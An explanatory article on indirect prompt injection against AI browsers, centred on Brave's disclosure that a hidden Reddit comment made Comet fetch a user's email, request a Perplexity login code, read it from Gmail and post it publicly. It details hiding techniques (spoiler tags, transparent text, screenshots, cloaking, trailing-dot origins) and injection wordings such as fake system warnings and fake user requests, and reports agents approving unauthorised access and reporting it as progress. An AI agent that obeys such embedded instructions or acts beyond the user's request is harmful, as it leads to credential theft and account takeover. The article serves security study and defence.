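# Credential theft through AI browser summaries: hidden page text, agent privileges and one-time passwords

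## Background: page summaries, browser agents and login codes

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can read web pages and, in many products, act on them. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are examples. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout as an ordinary browser window with the assistant in a side panel, where the user can ask about the page on screen or give it a task such as filling in a form.

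An attacker can steal a login code from someone who only asks an AI browser to summarise the current page. The attacker writes instructions into the page, often where visitors won't notice them. When the user asks for a summary, the browser's assistant follows those instructions, opens the user's mailbox, copies a login code and sends it to the attacker. In August 2025 the security team at Brave, a rival browser company, disclosed an attack of this kind on the Comet browser. The software developer Simon Willison summarised it the same month in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025). The attack depends on how language models take in text and on how websites use email to decide who owns an account.

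### From a page to a summary

The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). When the user asks for a summary, the browser extracts the page's content, or takes a screenshot of it, and adds it to the model's context, which is all the text and images the model receives at one moment. The context also includes the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. The model writes the summary by continuing from this context. According to the Brave report that Willison quotes, Comet passed part of the page straight to the model without separating the user's instructions from the page's text.

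An assistant that can only write produces a few paragraphs in a side panel for a person to read and judge. An agent is an assistant that can also take actions. Its model can produce a tool call, a short piece of structured text that the browser software carries out, such as an instruction to open an address, click a button or type characters. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the resulting loop. The software turns the current page into input for the model, the model returns one or more actions, the software performs them, and the resulting page becomes the next input. The user gives the task once, at the start. The agent also keeps a history of what it has read and done, so data from one page remain in its context after it moves to another.

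Products fall at different points between these designs. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven of them early that year. The most restrictive gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed prompt format. Most of the least restrictive let the agent use the browser much as a person would. Brave, Edge and Firefox had the more limited agents, while Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome had the more powerful ones. So the same request for a summary can start quite different processes in two similar-looking browsers.

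A full browser agent asked to summarise a page may also take other actions. In one of Hossen's test scenarios, a support engineer asks an agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. According to a note on the page, the work is blocked until someone clears an access review. The agent follows the link, approves a third party's request for access to the account, and reports the approval as progress. In this scenario and a related one, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 undefended attack runs, and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note instead. The tests used Hossen's own server, which had no login or second confirmation step. The attack would have been harder on a real service that made the user re-enter a password before granting access.

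### Instructions inside the page

The note in that experiment is an indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone places instructions in content that the AI reads for the user, and the AI follows them as if the user had given them. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. At first, the typical case was a person typing manipulative text into a chatbot to get around its rules, which mostly put the chatbot's owner at risk.

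The first systematic account of the indirect form came from Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Their point was that once an application fetches web pages, emails or documents for its model, an attacker no longer needs access to the chat. It is enough to leave text where the application will pick it up. They described several routes for getting it there:

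- put it on a public page and wait for someone's assistant to retrieve it;
- email it to a person whose assistant processes incoming mail;
- trick the user into pasting it into the chat;
- conceal it, for instance inside an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

They also classified the possible harms, which range from data theft and fraud to self-spreading malware and distorted summaries. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications.

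Greshake and colleagues observed that page text invisible to the user could still reach and influence Bing Chat, which could read and summarise the current page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. This was two and a half years before the Comet disclosure. An attacker still had to work largely through the user, with a false summary, a link to a scam site or a persuasive request for personal details. Greshake and colleagues expected that once assistants could read and send email, attacks would no longer need the user to act.

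David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains most clearly why a model follows instructions in a page it was only supposed to summarise. It compares the problem with an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and passes the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret that input as a command.

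A language model has no separate slot of this kind. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens, and processes them all the same way, by predicting what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, the model has no inherent way to distinguish that instruction from the data the developer expected. Developers can reduce the risk by labelling outside text and training models to give it less authority. However, the labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model less likely to obey hidden instructions without making obedience impossible. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem in the way that programmers fixed SQL injection, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently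 confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party induces to use its privileges on that party's behalf.

### Origins, cookies and logged-in sessions

Almost any web page can contain scripts, small programs that run inside the browser, and some are malicious. An ordinary browser's main protection is the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port, a number that identifies a service on the host. The port is usually left out of the address because each scheme has a default. Under the internet standard on the subject, *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), `http://example.com/` and `http://example.com/path/file` share an origin. `https://example.com/` has a different origin because its scheme is https, and `http://www.example.com/`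 has a third because its host name is different.

This rule stops a malicious page in one tab from reading the mail in a mailbox open in another. But it mostly restricts reading. Barth explains that browsers generally permit a page to send information to another origin, since a browser that blocked all such requests could not follow links. An attacker's page can therefore send out any information it has, though it normally has none worth sending.

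The valuable data are accessible through logged-in sessions. When someone logs in, the site generates a random secret and sends it to the browser. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, part of a guide from the US standards agency, describes cookies as by far the most common way to maintain these sessions. A cookie is a small piece of data that the browser stores and attaches to later requests to the same site. The site treats any request with the right secret as coming from the user, so the user does not have to retype the password for every page.

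An agent that works in the user's own browser can use all these sessions. It needs no password to open the mailbox, because the browser attaches the cookie to the agent's requests just as it does to the user's. The same-origin policy doesn't stop the agent either, because the policy restricts scripts that belong to pages, and the agent isn't one. It can read a page on one origin and then act on another, much as a person copies text from one tab and pastes it into another. The policy never restricted people from doing that, since, as Wang and colleagues point out, a person who copies and pastes knows about the transfer and has chosen it. With an agent, the data move between origins in the same way without anyone having chosen the transfer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that where the agent can read across origins, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

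### One-time passwords and the mailbox

A one-time password (OTP) is a short code that a user enters to prove their identity. It works only once and expires quickly. Some codes are computed by an authenticator app or a small hardware device, using a secret key shared with the site and either the current time or a counter. For others, the site generates a random number and sends it by text message, phone call or email. Standards writers sometimes reserve the term OTP for codes that a device computes, but everyday usage covers both kinds. A login link is a variant of the emailed code in which the user opens a web address containing a random string instead of typing a code.

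NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (2025) requires codes that a site sends to have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. These limits work well against a thief who finds the code the next day, but much less well against software that is reading the mailbox when the code arrives. NIST classes both kinds of code as not phishing-resistant, and it bars sending login codes by email. The ban does not cover codes for account recovery, where control of a mailbox matters most.

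*Lost & Found*, a talk by Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025) at the Black Hat security conference, describes how password recovery works. When a person who cannot log in clicks "forgot password", the site generates a recovery token, either a code or a link, and sends it to an address the account holder registered earlier. The person retrieves the token, submits it and chooses a new password. Anyone can start this process, because a person who has lost a password cannot log in to request a new one. The site checks for access to the recovery channel but cannot verify who is reading the messages there. Rao and colleagues call recovery insecure by design for this reason. They found at least one security issue at each of the 22 popular sites they tested, and their examples of bad practice include a token that stayed valid for a week.

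Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key* (2018), examined 239 high-traffic websites and found that 92.5% used email to reset passwords. At 81.1% of the sites, access to the mailbox was enough to take over the account. Financial sites were the main exception because they usually required more than one proof of identity.

More recently, Wang, Arora and Reiter examined the login and recovery procedures of 50 major sites in late 2024 for *The 2FA Illusion* (2025). Of these, 49 let users log in with a single proof of identity. Only 8 of them accepted an emailed code or link directly as that proof, but when password resets were included, access to the mailbox alone was enough at 44. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof in addition to the password, reduced the problem considerably. Even with it switched on, however, access to the mailbox alone was enough at 6 of the 33 sites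 that offered it, because a person could use email both to reset the password and to provide the second proof.

These are small samples of prominent sites, and the 2024 survey left out the extra checks that some sites run when a login comes from an unfamiliar device or place. A thief in another country might well fail at some of the 44 sites. Even so, the general picture has held for years, and it means that the secret a browser agent is tricked into revealing does not need to exist when the attack begins. The agent can request a recovery code, wait for the email and read it, as happened in the attack on Comet.

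### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an AI system is open to data theft by prompt injection when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to send the data out, which security specialists call exfiltration. Willison defines external communication broadly, including making a request to another service, loading an image from an attacker's server, or showing the user a link to click.

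A full browser agent in a logged-in browser meets all three conditions by default. The logged-in sessions give it access to private data, any page can supply untrusted content, and the browser can send requests. Email alone nearly meets them, since a mailbox holds private messages, receives text from strangers and can send replies. Willison gives the example of an email that asks the recipient's assistant to forward password-reset messages to an outsider and then delete them.

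The three conditions describe theft, and they fit some other attacks less well. The agent in Hossen's billing scenario did not send a secret anywhere. It pressed a button, and in a real service that approval would have let the third party collect the data directly. The conditions fit the theft of a login code well, and they provide a practical test for any defence, because the theft fails if one of them is missing. ChatGPT Atlas, for example, has a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended this mode for tasks that do not involve the user's accounts. Willison (2025) reproduced his statement in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* and called this recommendation "very smart". However, an agent in this mode cannot deal with the user's email. Untrusted content is much harder to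 give up in a tool whose purpose is to read the web, so unless models can learn to ignore the instructions they find there, protection has to come from restricting the accounts an agent can reach or the places it can send data.

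## How a request to summarise a Reddit page leaked a login code

The attack on Comet met all three of Willison's conditions with a single Reddit comment. Artem Chaikin, a mobile security engineer at Brave, found the flaw in July 2025. Brave was enabling its own assistant, Leo, to act on web pages, and its security team was comparing the design with existing products, including Comet and the browser agent Nanobrowser. Chaikin and Sahib (2025) published the details in August, in the blog post that Willison summarised under the same title.

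In the demonstration, the user only opens a Reddit thread and clicks Comet's button for summarising the current page. The agent then looks up the user's email address, requests a login code from Perplexity, reads the code in the user's Gmail account and posts the address and code on Reddit, where the attacker can collect them.

### The comment and the click

Anyone with a Reddit account can comment on most posts and put text behind a spoiler tag, which covers the words until a reader clicks on them. The instructions in the demonstration were behind such a tag. A person scrolling through the thread would see a blocked-out patch, but the words were still part of the page, and Comet's model received them with the rest of the text.

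Websites strip out or disable any code that users submit, because a script posted in a comment could otherwise run in other visitors' browsers as if it belonged to the site. That protection did not apply here because the comment contained only ordinary sentences, which were harmless to any reader except a model with control of a browser. An attacker using this method also does not need to own a website, break into one or lure anybody to it, since Reddit already has the readers.

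By clicking the button, the user gave Comet permission to read the page, which is all a summary requires. The user knowingly gave no other permission during the attack. However, Comet did not restrict its assistant to reading when the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant could also open other sites and type into them. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to open a mailbox and send emails to summarise a Reddit discussion.

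### The user's email address

An attacker who leaves a comment on a public thread does not know who will read it, so the agent first found out who the user was. It opened the account page on Perplexity's website, which it could access because the user was logged in, and read the email address there.

The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the Reddit page from reading the account page, but it did not stop the agent. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" against such an attack. They say the same of cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which lets a site choose which other origins can read its data.

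The attack needed the user's email address twice, first for the agent to type into a login form and later for the attacker to type into another one. An email address is not much of a secret by itself, and many people publish theirs.

### A dot at the end of the host name

Perplexity lets people sign in with a one-time passcode sent by email, and its *Troubleshooting & Support* page links to advice for users who have not received theirs. Requesting a code requires entering an email address in the login form. The user in the demonstration was already logged in, and a site normally has no reason to show a login form to someone with a valid session. The injected instructions got around this by sending the agent to `perplexity.ai.`, with a dot after the final letter.

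Both spellings lead to the same servers. In the domain name system, the directory computers use to find a site's servers, a full name technically ends with a dot, which stands for the system's root. People almost always leave the dot out, and software works without it.

Browsers, however, treat the two spellings as different names. The web's URL Standard, maintained by the WHATWG group, describes `example.com` and `example.com.` as "not equivalent and typically treated as distinct". The host name is one of the three parts of an origin, so the two names also belong to different origins. Van Kesteren (2022), an editor of the standard, confirmed this in a discussion about trailing dots, but was not sure whether the people working on the standard had explicitly considered such names before.

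In a 2014 exchange on a web standards mailing list, Smith and another participant observed that Chrome kept separate storage for a hostname with and without the trailing dot, and that Firefox's engine also seemed to treat the two as separate origins. Comet uses the same browser code as Chrome. It held the user's login cookie for `perplexity.ai` but did not send it to `perplexity.ai.`, so Perplexity's server treated the request as coming from a new visitor and returned a login form. The agent filled in the address it had just read, and Perplexity emailed a code. The user remained logged in at `perplexity.ai`.

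When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it checks the site's certificate, a signed file showing that the server has the right to use a particular host name. Under the URL Standard, the browser ignores a trailing dot when it compares the host name with the certificate. Perplexity's certificate was therefore valid for both names, so the browser had no reason to show a certificate warning, and the login page was Perplexity's real one.

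In this step the separation between origins worked as intended, which helped the attacker. Smith had already pointed out in 2014 that an attacker could use this separation to get around HSTS, a setting that makes browsers connect to a site only over encryption.

This type of attack does not need the dot on a site where the user is logged out, because the agent would find a login form at the ordinary address. Willison describes the request for a code as an account recovery flow, while Chaikin and Sahib describe an ordinary login. There is little difference between the two on a site that accepts an emailed code as the only proof of identity.

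### The code in the mailbox

The agent then opened Gmail and read the code in Perplexity's email. The user was also logged in there, so the session cookie again gave the agent access. Google may have asked for a password and a second proof of identity when the user first logged in, but a mail service does not normally repeat those checks for every message. A check for unfamiliar devices would not have helped either, because the agent was running in the user's own browser.

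Sending a login code through a separate channel is supposed to show that the account's owner is taking part in the login. NIST therefore requires the person to transfer the code between the channels. It allows both channels to end on the same device only if the device does not leak information from one to the other without the person's participation. NIST does not accept email for login codes, but this condition explains what went wrong here. The agent took the code from the mailbox while the user was waiting for a summary, and Perplexity could not tell that the account's owner had played no part.

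### The reply on Reddit

The agent sent the address and the code to the attacker by posting them as a reply to the original comment. It used the user's Reddit account, and Reddit handled the reply like any other comment from that person. Comet did not ask the user to approve the reply.

The same-origin policy offered no protection because it mostly restricts reading data, and the agent was sending it. Blocking connections to suspicious servers, as many company networks do, would not have helped either. The attacker did not need a server, because the agent sent the data to Reddit, a site the user had chosen to visit.

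Because the reply was public, any other reader of the thread could have used the code before the attacker did. The reply would also have linked the user's Reddit name to their email address for as long as it stayed up, even after the code expired.

### What the attacker gained

With the email address and the code, the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity's support page indicates that users need to be logged in to the right account to see their past threads and use paid features, so the attacker would presumably have gained access to those too. The attacker did not get the Gmail password or lasting access to the mailbox, so to steal another code later, they would have needed the agent to follow their instructions again.

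The takeover also depended on Perplexity accepting a code from the attacker's browser that a different browser had requested. Some sites accept a code only in the browser session that requested it. An attacker targeting those sites would have to request the code from their own computer and use the victim's agent only to read it. That is a small change, but the attacker would need to know the victim's email address and be ready before the agent opens the mailbox.

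Chaikin and Sahib warn that the same method could reach bank accounts, corporate systems and cloud storage. This is a reasonable inference, since the agent could open any site where the user was logged in. But they demonstrated it only on a Perplexity account, which required just an emailed code to log in. Many banks would probably be harder to attack because, as Li and colleagues found, financial sites usually require more than one proof of identity.

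Brave's researchers built the demonstration as a proof of concept. It showed that the attack could work from start to finish in Comet in July 2025, but the researchers did not say how often it succeeded and reported no thefts from real users.

If Perplexity kept to something like NIST's ten-minute limit, which is only a US guideline, an attacker would have had to see the reply and enter the code within minutes. A person checking the thread now and then would miss most of the codes, but a simple program could watch for new replies and submit each code at once. The comment could stay up for weeks, so the attacker did not need to know when a victim would arrive.

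The victim also had to be using Comet while logged in to Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit. That combination is fairly common among people who use the browser for everyday tasks, but relatively few people used it that way that summer. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Perplexity initially offered Comet only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and to selected people on a waiting list. It made the browser free for everyone on 2 October 2025, six weeks after Brave's disclosure.

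### Disclosure and repair

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, the day it was discovered. Two days later Perplexity acknowledged the report and introduced a first fix. Brave tested the browser again on 28 July, found that the fix was incomplete and sent Perplexity further details. On 11 August it gave a week's notice of its plan to publish. Its final test, on 13 August, indicated that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published the details on 20 August.

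Further testing after publication showed that this was too optimistic. Brave added a correction at the end of the post's timeline, saying that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack and that Brave had reported it again.

The test on 13 August could have been misleading. When programmers fix an ordinary bug, they can often find the faulty code and confirm that it is gone. A language model processes instructions and page text as one sequence, so there may be no such code to find. Even if testers confirm that the model ignores the comments they have written, a differently worded comment may still work.

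Perplexity's public account was more positive. Its head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to identify and repair it, according to PPC Land. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser* also mentions Perplexity's updates, but reports Brave's view that they did not fully resolve the issue. Perplexity may have meant only the particular attack in the demonstration, while Brave's correction was about "the kind of attack described here". If so, both statements could be true, and Comet's users would still have been at risk from other versions of the attack.

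Brave makes a competing browser, with nearly 100 million users by its own count, so it had a commercial interest in Comet's reputation. That is a reason for caution about its broader comments on rivals, but there is little doubt that the flaw was real. Perplexity acknowledged it within two days and did not dispute it in the statement that PPC Land quotes. Perplexity also had earlier evidence of the danger. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the firm's security audit before Comet's launch, which showed that web pages could be used to extract a user's Gmail data.

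Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content when sending both to the model, and check the model's proposed actions against the user's request. They also recommended that browsers require the user's confirmation for sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. Willison doubted that separating instructions from page content could work, because models cannot reliably tell them apart, and noted that Brave was building the same type of product itself. He strongly expected that no agentic browser extension could be made safe. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had implemented several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas.

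### Later findings on Comet

About a week after Brave's disclosure, the security firm LayerX reported another attack on Comet, in which a link with instructions in its web address could make the assistant send a user's emails and calendar data to an attacker. According to PPC Land, Perplexity replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the reports as not applicable.

In October 2025 Brave showed that Comet would also follow instructions written in nearly invisible text in a screenshot. Brave's post, which Willison quotes, repeats the warning that someone who merely summarises a Reddit post could lose money or private data. The next day, Perplexity's security team was more cautious than the company's head of communications had been about the August flaw. In a post that PPC Land quotes, the team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry".

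In June 2026, LayerX published another attack, called BioShocking. It presents the request for sensitive data as part of a game with invented rules, which leads the agent to ignore its usual restrictions. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, lists Comet and ChatGPT Atlas among the browsers that LayerX tricked. Horne reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) that all six tools in the test leaked data and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month. BioShocking uses a different technique from Brave's, so the result does not show whether a hidden Reddit comment would still work. But ten months after Brave's disclosure, attackers could still trick Comet into revealing sensitive data.

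## How hidden page text becomes an instruction

In Brave's Reddit demonstration, Comet's model received words that a spoiler tag hid from readers. Such gaps arise because an AI browser draws one version of a page on the screen for the user and prepares another for the model. For the model's version, the browser can extract the page's text, pass on the page's underlying structure, use an outline designed for screen readers, or take a screenshot. Each method lets through different content that a person would miss, and some products combine several methods.

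### Extracted text

Websites send pages as HTML, which is text with tags that mark the headings, paragraphs and links. Styling rules, written in CSS, set the size, colour and position of each part. The simplest way to prepare a page for a model is to remove the tags and keep the words. This makes the page much shorter, but it also removes the styling that hid some of the words. White text on a white background, text in a tiny font and a comment that the site had collapsed can all become ordinary sentences, in the same format as the article around them.

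A browser can leave out some hidden text at this stage. The standard `innerText` property, for example, skips elements that the page's styling rules remove from display. But it returns text that is transparent, matches the background or sits beyond the edge of the screen, because the browser still lays out this text.

A model that receives hidden text does not always follow it. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested this with a small company assistant that could search an internal database and fetch web pages. They put white text on a white background in a blog post and asked the assistant for a summary. The hidden text directed it to look up a secret in the database and send it to the researchers' server. They tried many wordings, each once per model. The attempts succeeded 72.4% of the time with Grok 4 and 0.0% of the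 time with OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano. These are 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. Every model received the same hidden text, so the difference came from how the models handled it.

Emails often use HTML too, and the same hiding methods work there. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney hid instructions in an email and gave it to a summariser with no safeguards.

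### The page's underlying structure

When a browser loads a page, it turns the HTML into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Scripts on the page can then add, move or remove elements. An agent that reads the DOM can receive text that never appears on the screen, such as developers' notes in HTML comments and the extra values, called attributes, attached to elements.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page advertising "military glasses" that contained 24 injection attempts. The attacker apparently wanted an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. Some of the attempts were hidden in HTML attributes, and others in transparent or zero-size text. One script stored the instructions in encoded form, then decoded them and added them to the page after a delay. A security scanner that checks only the original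 HTML could miss such text, but an agent that reads the finished page could receive it.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, describe an attack that needed only transparent text on a web page to exploit Opera Neon, an AI browser then open only to early testers. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the browser processed its whole HTML structure, including the transparent text. The agent then opened the user's Opera account page, read the email address there and sent it to the attacker's server.

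Opera fixed the flaw on 20 October 2025, six days after Brave reported it, and Brave confirmed that its demonstration no longer worked. Opera had rated the risk as low, partly because its own staff could reproduce the attack in only 10% of attempts. That rate is still a concern, because one page can attract many visitors and an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Opera also pointed out that an attacker would have to lure the user to a particular page. This is a more serious obstacle, but an attacker can avoid it by posting on a site that people already visit, as in the Reddit demonstration.

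The page's structure can also help a model recognise an injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 100 different injections from real web pages and gave 13 models each page in four formats to summarise. One format, the snapshot, was a structured outline of the page as the browser displayed it. Another, the raw response, contained everything the server had sent, including technical information that precedes the page. The researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

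| Format given to the model | Model followed the injection | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher figure for plain text to the loss of tags and styling that can help a model recognize a passage as hidden or out of place. Many of the HTML and raw-response runs failed because the page was too long for the model. These failures lower the figures for those formats, but excluding them would raise the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, still well below the figure for plain text.

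All of these rates are low, probably partly because most of the injections were simple, fixed commands not adapted to a particular model. The experiment also measured only whether the injection changed the model's answer. The models had no browser to control, so the results do not show how often an agent would go on to open a mailbox.

### The accessibility tree

Browsers also build an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page for screen readers and other assistive software. It lists items such as headings, buttons and text fields, each with a name and a role. The outline suits agents because it is short and identifies what they can click.

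The accessibility tree normally leaves out HTML comments and elements that styling rules remove from display, but it includes text written for people who cannot see the page, such as image descriptions and labels for icon-only buttons. An attacker who controls an image description can put instructions in it that most sighted users will never read. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in image descriptions on live pages. Their snapshot format resembles an accessibility tree, so the 1.1% result for that format gives a rough idea of how models treat simple injections that arrive this way.

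### Screenshots

A screenshot contains only what the browser draws, so it excludes HTML comments, attributes and fully transparent text. The model may still pick up text that the user misses, because software can detect differences in colour that people overlook.

Comet's assistant let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image by writing them in faint light blue on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to its model with the user's question, and the assistant followed the hidden instructions. The researchers suspected that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October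 2025 and published it on 21 October.

A filter that removes suspicious passages from the page's text would not have stopped this attack, because the words existed only in a picture. An attacker does not need to upload an image file. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found used a script to draw hidden text onto a canvas, an area of the page where scripts can draw graphics.

### Which browsers read hidden elements

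Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether the agents in seven products read hidden page text in late January and early February 2026. Their test page listed animals that a fictional Alice liked, including one that appeared only in a hidden element. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included the hidden animal, the agent had read the hidden text. When an agent left it out, they tried at least three more times in new chats.

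ChatGPT Atlas (with and without agent mode) and Claude for Chrome read the hidden element. Comet, Chrome with Gemini, Edge, Firefox and Brave's Leo did not.

Comet's result doesn't necessarily conflict with Brave's attacks on it, which used concealed text. The test covered only one sentence in one hidden element, and a browser that skips such elements may still pass its model the text behind a Reddit spoiler tag or faint writing in a picture. After Brave's reports, Perplexity may also have changed how Comet reads pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner stress that they recorded what the agents did, and the agents may be capable of more. For example, a model could have received the hidden sentence and left it out of its answer.

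The result for Atlas and Claude for Chrome shows only that an attacker can get hidden text to them, not that they obey it. Both also seemed to read some embedded parts of pages from images, so an attacker may be able to hide text in either the page's structure or a picture.

### Pages shown only to AI agents

An attacker who runs a website can send one version of a page to human visitors and another to AI agents, so the version people see doesn't need to contain any hidden text. This practice is called cloaking, and scammers have long used it to show harmless pages to search engines and security scanners.

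Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, explains how a site can recognise an agent. Some agents identify themselves in their requests. Others run on automation software that leaves traces in the browser, connect from a data centre, or fill in forms faster than a person could. The site collects these signs and sends the malicious version of the page only when they point to an agent.

To test the idea, Zychlinski built a site with technical documentation for programmers. People saw the documentation, while agents saw a page that required them to first authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski visited the site with Cursor, a programming tool, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases. The number of attempts is unknown.

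Cloaking is probably harder against an AI browser. If the user opens a page and then asks for a summary, the site has already sent its content before the agent starts work. Requests the agent sends from the user's own computer also look much like the user's ordinary browsing. Cloaking is better suited to further pages that the agent opens by itself, since the user may never look at them.

The agent's version of a cloaked page can show the instructions in large black letters at the top instead of hiding them, because no person will see that version.

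### Instructions in plain sight

Injected instructions can also work in text that people can see. When Brave's researchers tested Fellou, another AI browser, it somewhat resisted hidden instructions. However, it trusted visible text and sent a page's content to its model whenever the user asked the assistant to go to that page. Chaikin and Sahib showed that an attacker could therefore put instructions in visible text and take control of the agent as soon as it reached the page. The user did not have to request a summary or ask anything about the page. Brave reported this to Fellou on 20 August 2025 and published it two months later.

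Removing invisible text before the model receives it would therefore block some attacks, such as the one on Opera Neon, but not those that use visible text. People do not read every word on a page, particularly if they have asked for a summary instead. Unit 42 found one injection in visible text in the footer of a gambling site, where few visitors would have looked.

Invisible text is also difficult to define. A site may hide a menu until the user clicks on it, or put product details behind a tab, and a useful summary may need that content. Hidden spoilers are a normal part of discussion on Reddit. A filter that removed everything the user could not currently see would also remove any part of the page that was off screen. A filter that removed only text with suspicious styling would have to recognise every way of hiding text, including combinations of colour, size and overlapping elements,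 and would still leave visible instructions in place.

Hiding text mainly prevents the user from noticing the attack. The model may follow the instructions either way.

### Why a request for a summary is a good trigger

A summary request helps an attacker because it makes the browser load most or all of the page into the model's context, including parts the user would have skipped. The user also does not specify whether the assistant should follow links, load further pages or pass a check first, so a page can supply its own directions for these steps. The injected text can then present the theft as part of producing the summary, without making the agent abandon the task.

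Trail of Bits used this in its audit of Comet in April 2025. The testers built five working attacks, all of which began when a user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled. Each one sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The testers found four kinds of wording effective:

- directions for summarising the page, which the agent often followed because they appeared to concern the user's task;
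- fake security measures, such as a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to tell people from bots) or a tool for validating the page;
- fake system instructions, in a format that resembled a message from the browser's developer;
- fake user requests, in a format that resembled a new message from the user.

In one attack, the page contained instructions to collect its content from three addresses and combine the pieces. One address redirected the browser to Gmail, where the agent copied the emails as if they were a missing part of the article and submitted them to the attacker. The instructions did not have to mention email, so a safeguard that scanned the text for a request to open the mailbox would have found nothing suspicious.

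Another attack used two pages. The first contained a fake message from the user, saying they had asked for a summary of the wrong page and now wanted the agent to share personal information with the attacker's site. The second contained instructions for taking the emails. The agent still had the fake permission in its context when it reached the second page, and it acted as if the user had already agreed.

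The testers also wrote a fake system warning that threatened the agent with shutdown if it failed at its task. The first version, which contained several accidental misspellings, worked. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it.

Trail of Bits found this surprising and offered no explanation. The model may have learned to recognise similar warnings with correct spelling, but the audit did not test that. A tester who tried only the corrected version might have concluded that Comet resisted this kind of injection.

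Trail of Bits did not report how often each attack succeeded, so its findings do not show which kind of wording works best. Perplexity's security lead said the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch. In a demonstration that July, Brave used a different injection and still succeeded.

### Injections on the live web

The attacks on Comet, Opera Neon and Fellou were demonstrations by researchers. To find out what website owners and attackers are already doing, Khodayari and colleagues searched part of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their April 2026 study covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches, partly by hand. Most false matches came from harmless material such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

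They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 120,000. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Searches in two other databases of internet servers, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

Many of these injections could not have affected a summary in a typical AI browser. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the lines of metadata a server sends before the page. Headers are not part of the DOM and do not appear in a screenshot, so they would reach only software that passes the server's full response to a model. The header injections seem to be aimed mainly at programs that collect web pages in bulk.

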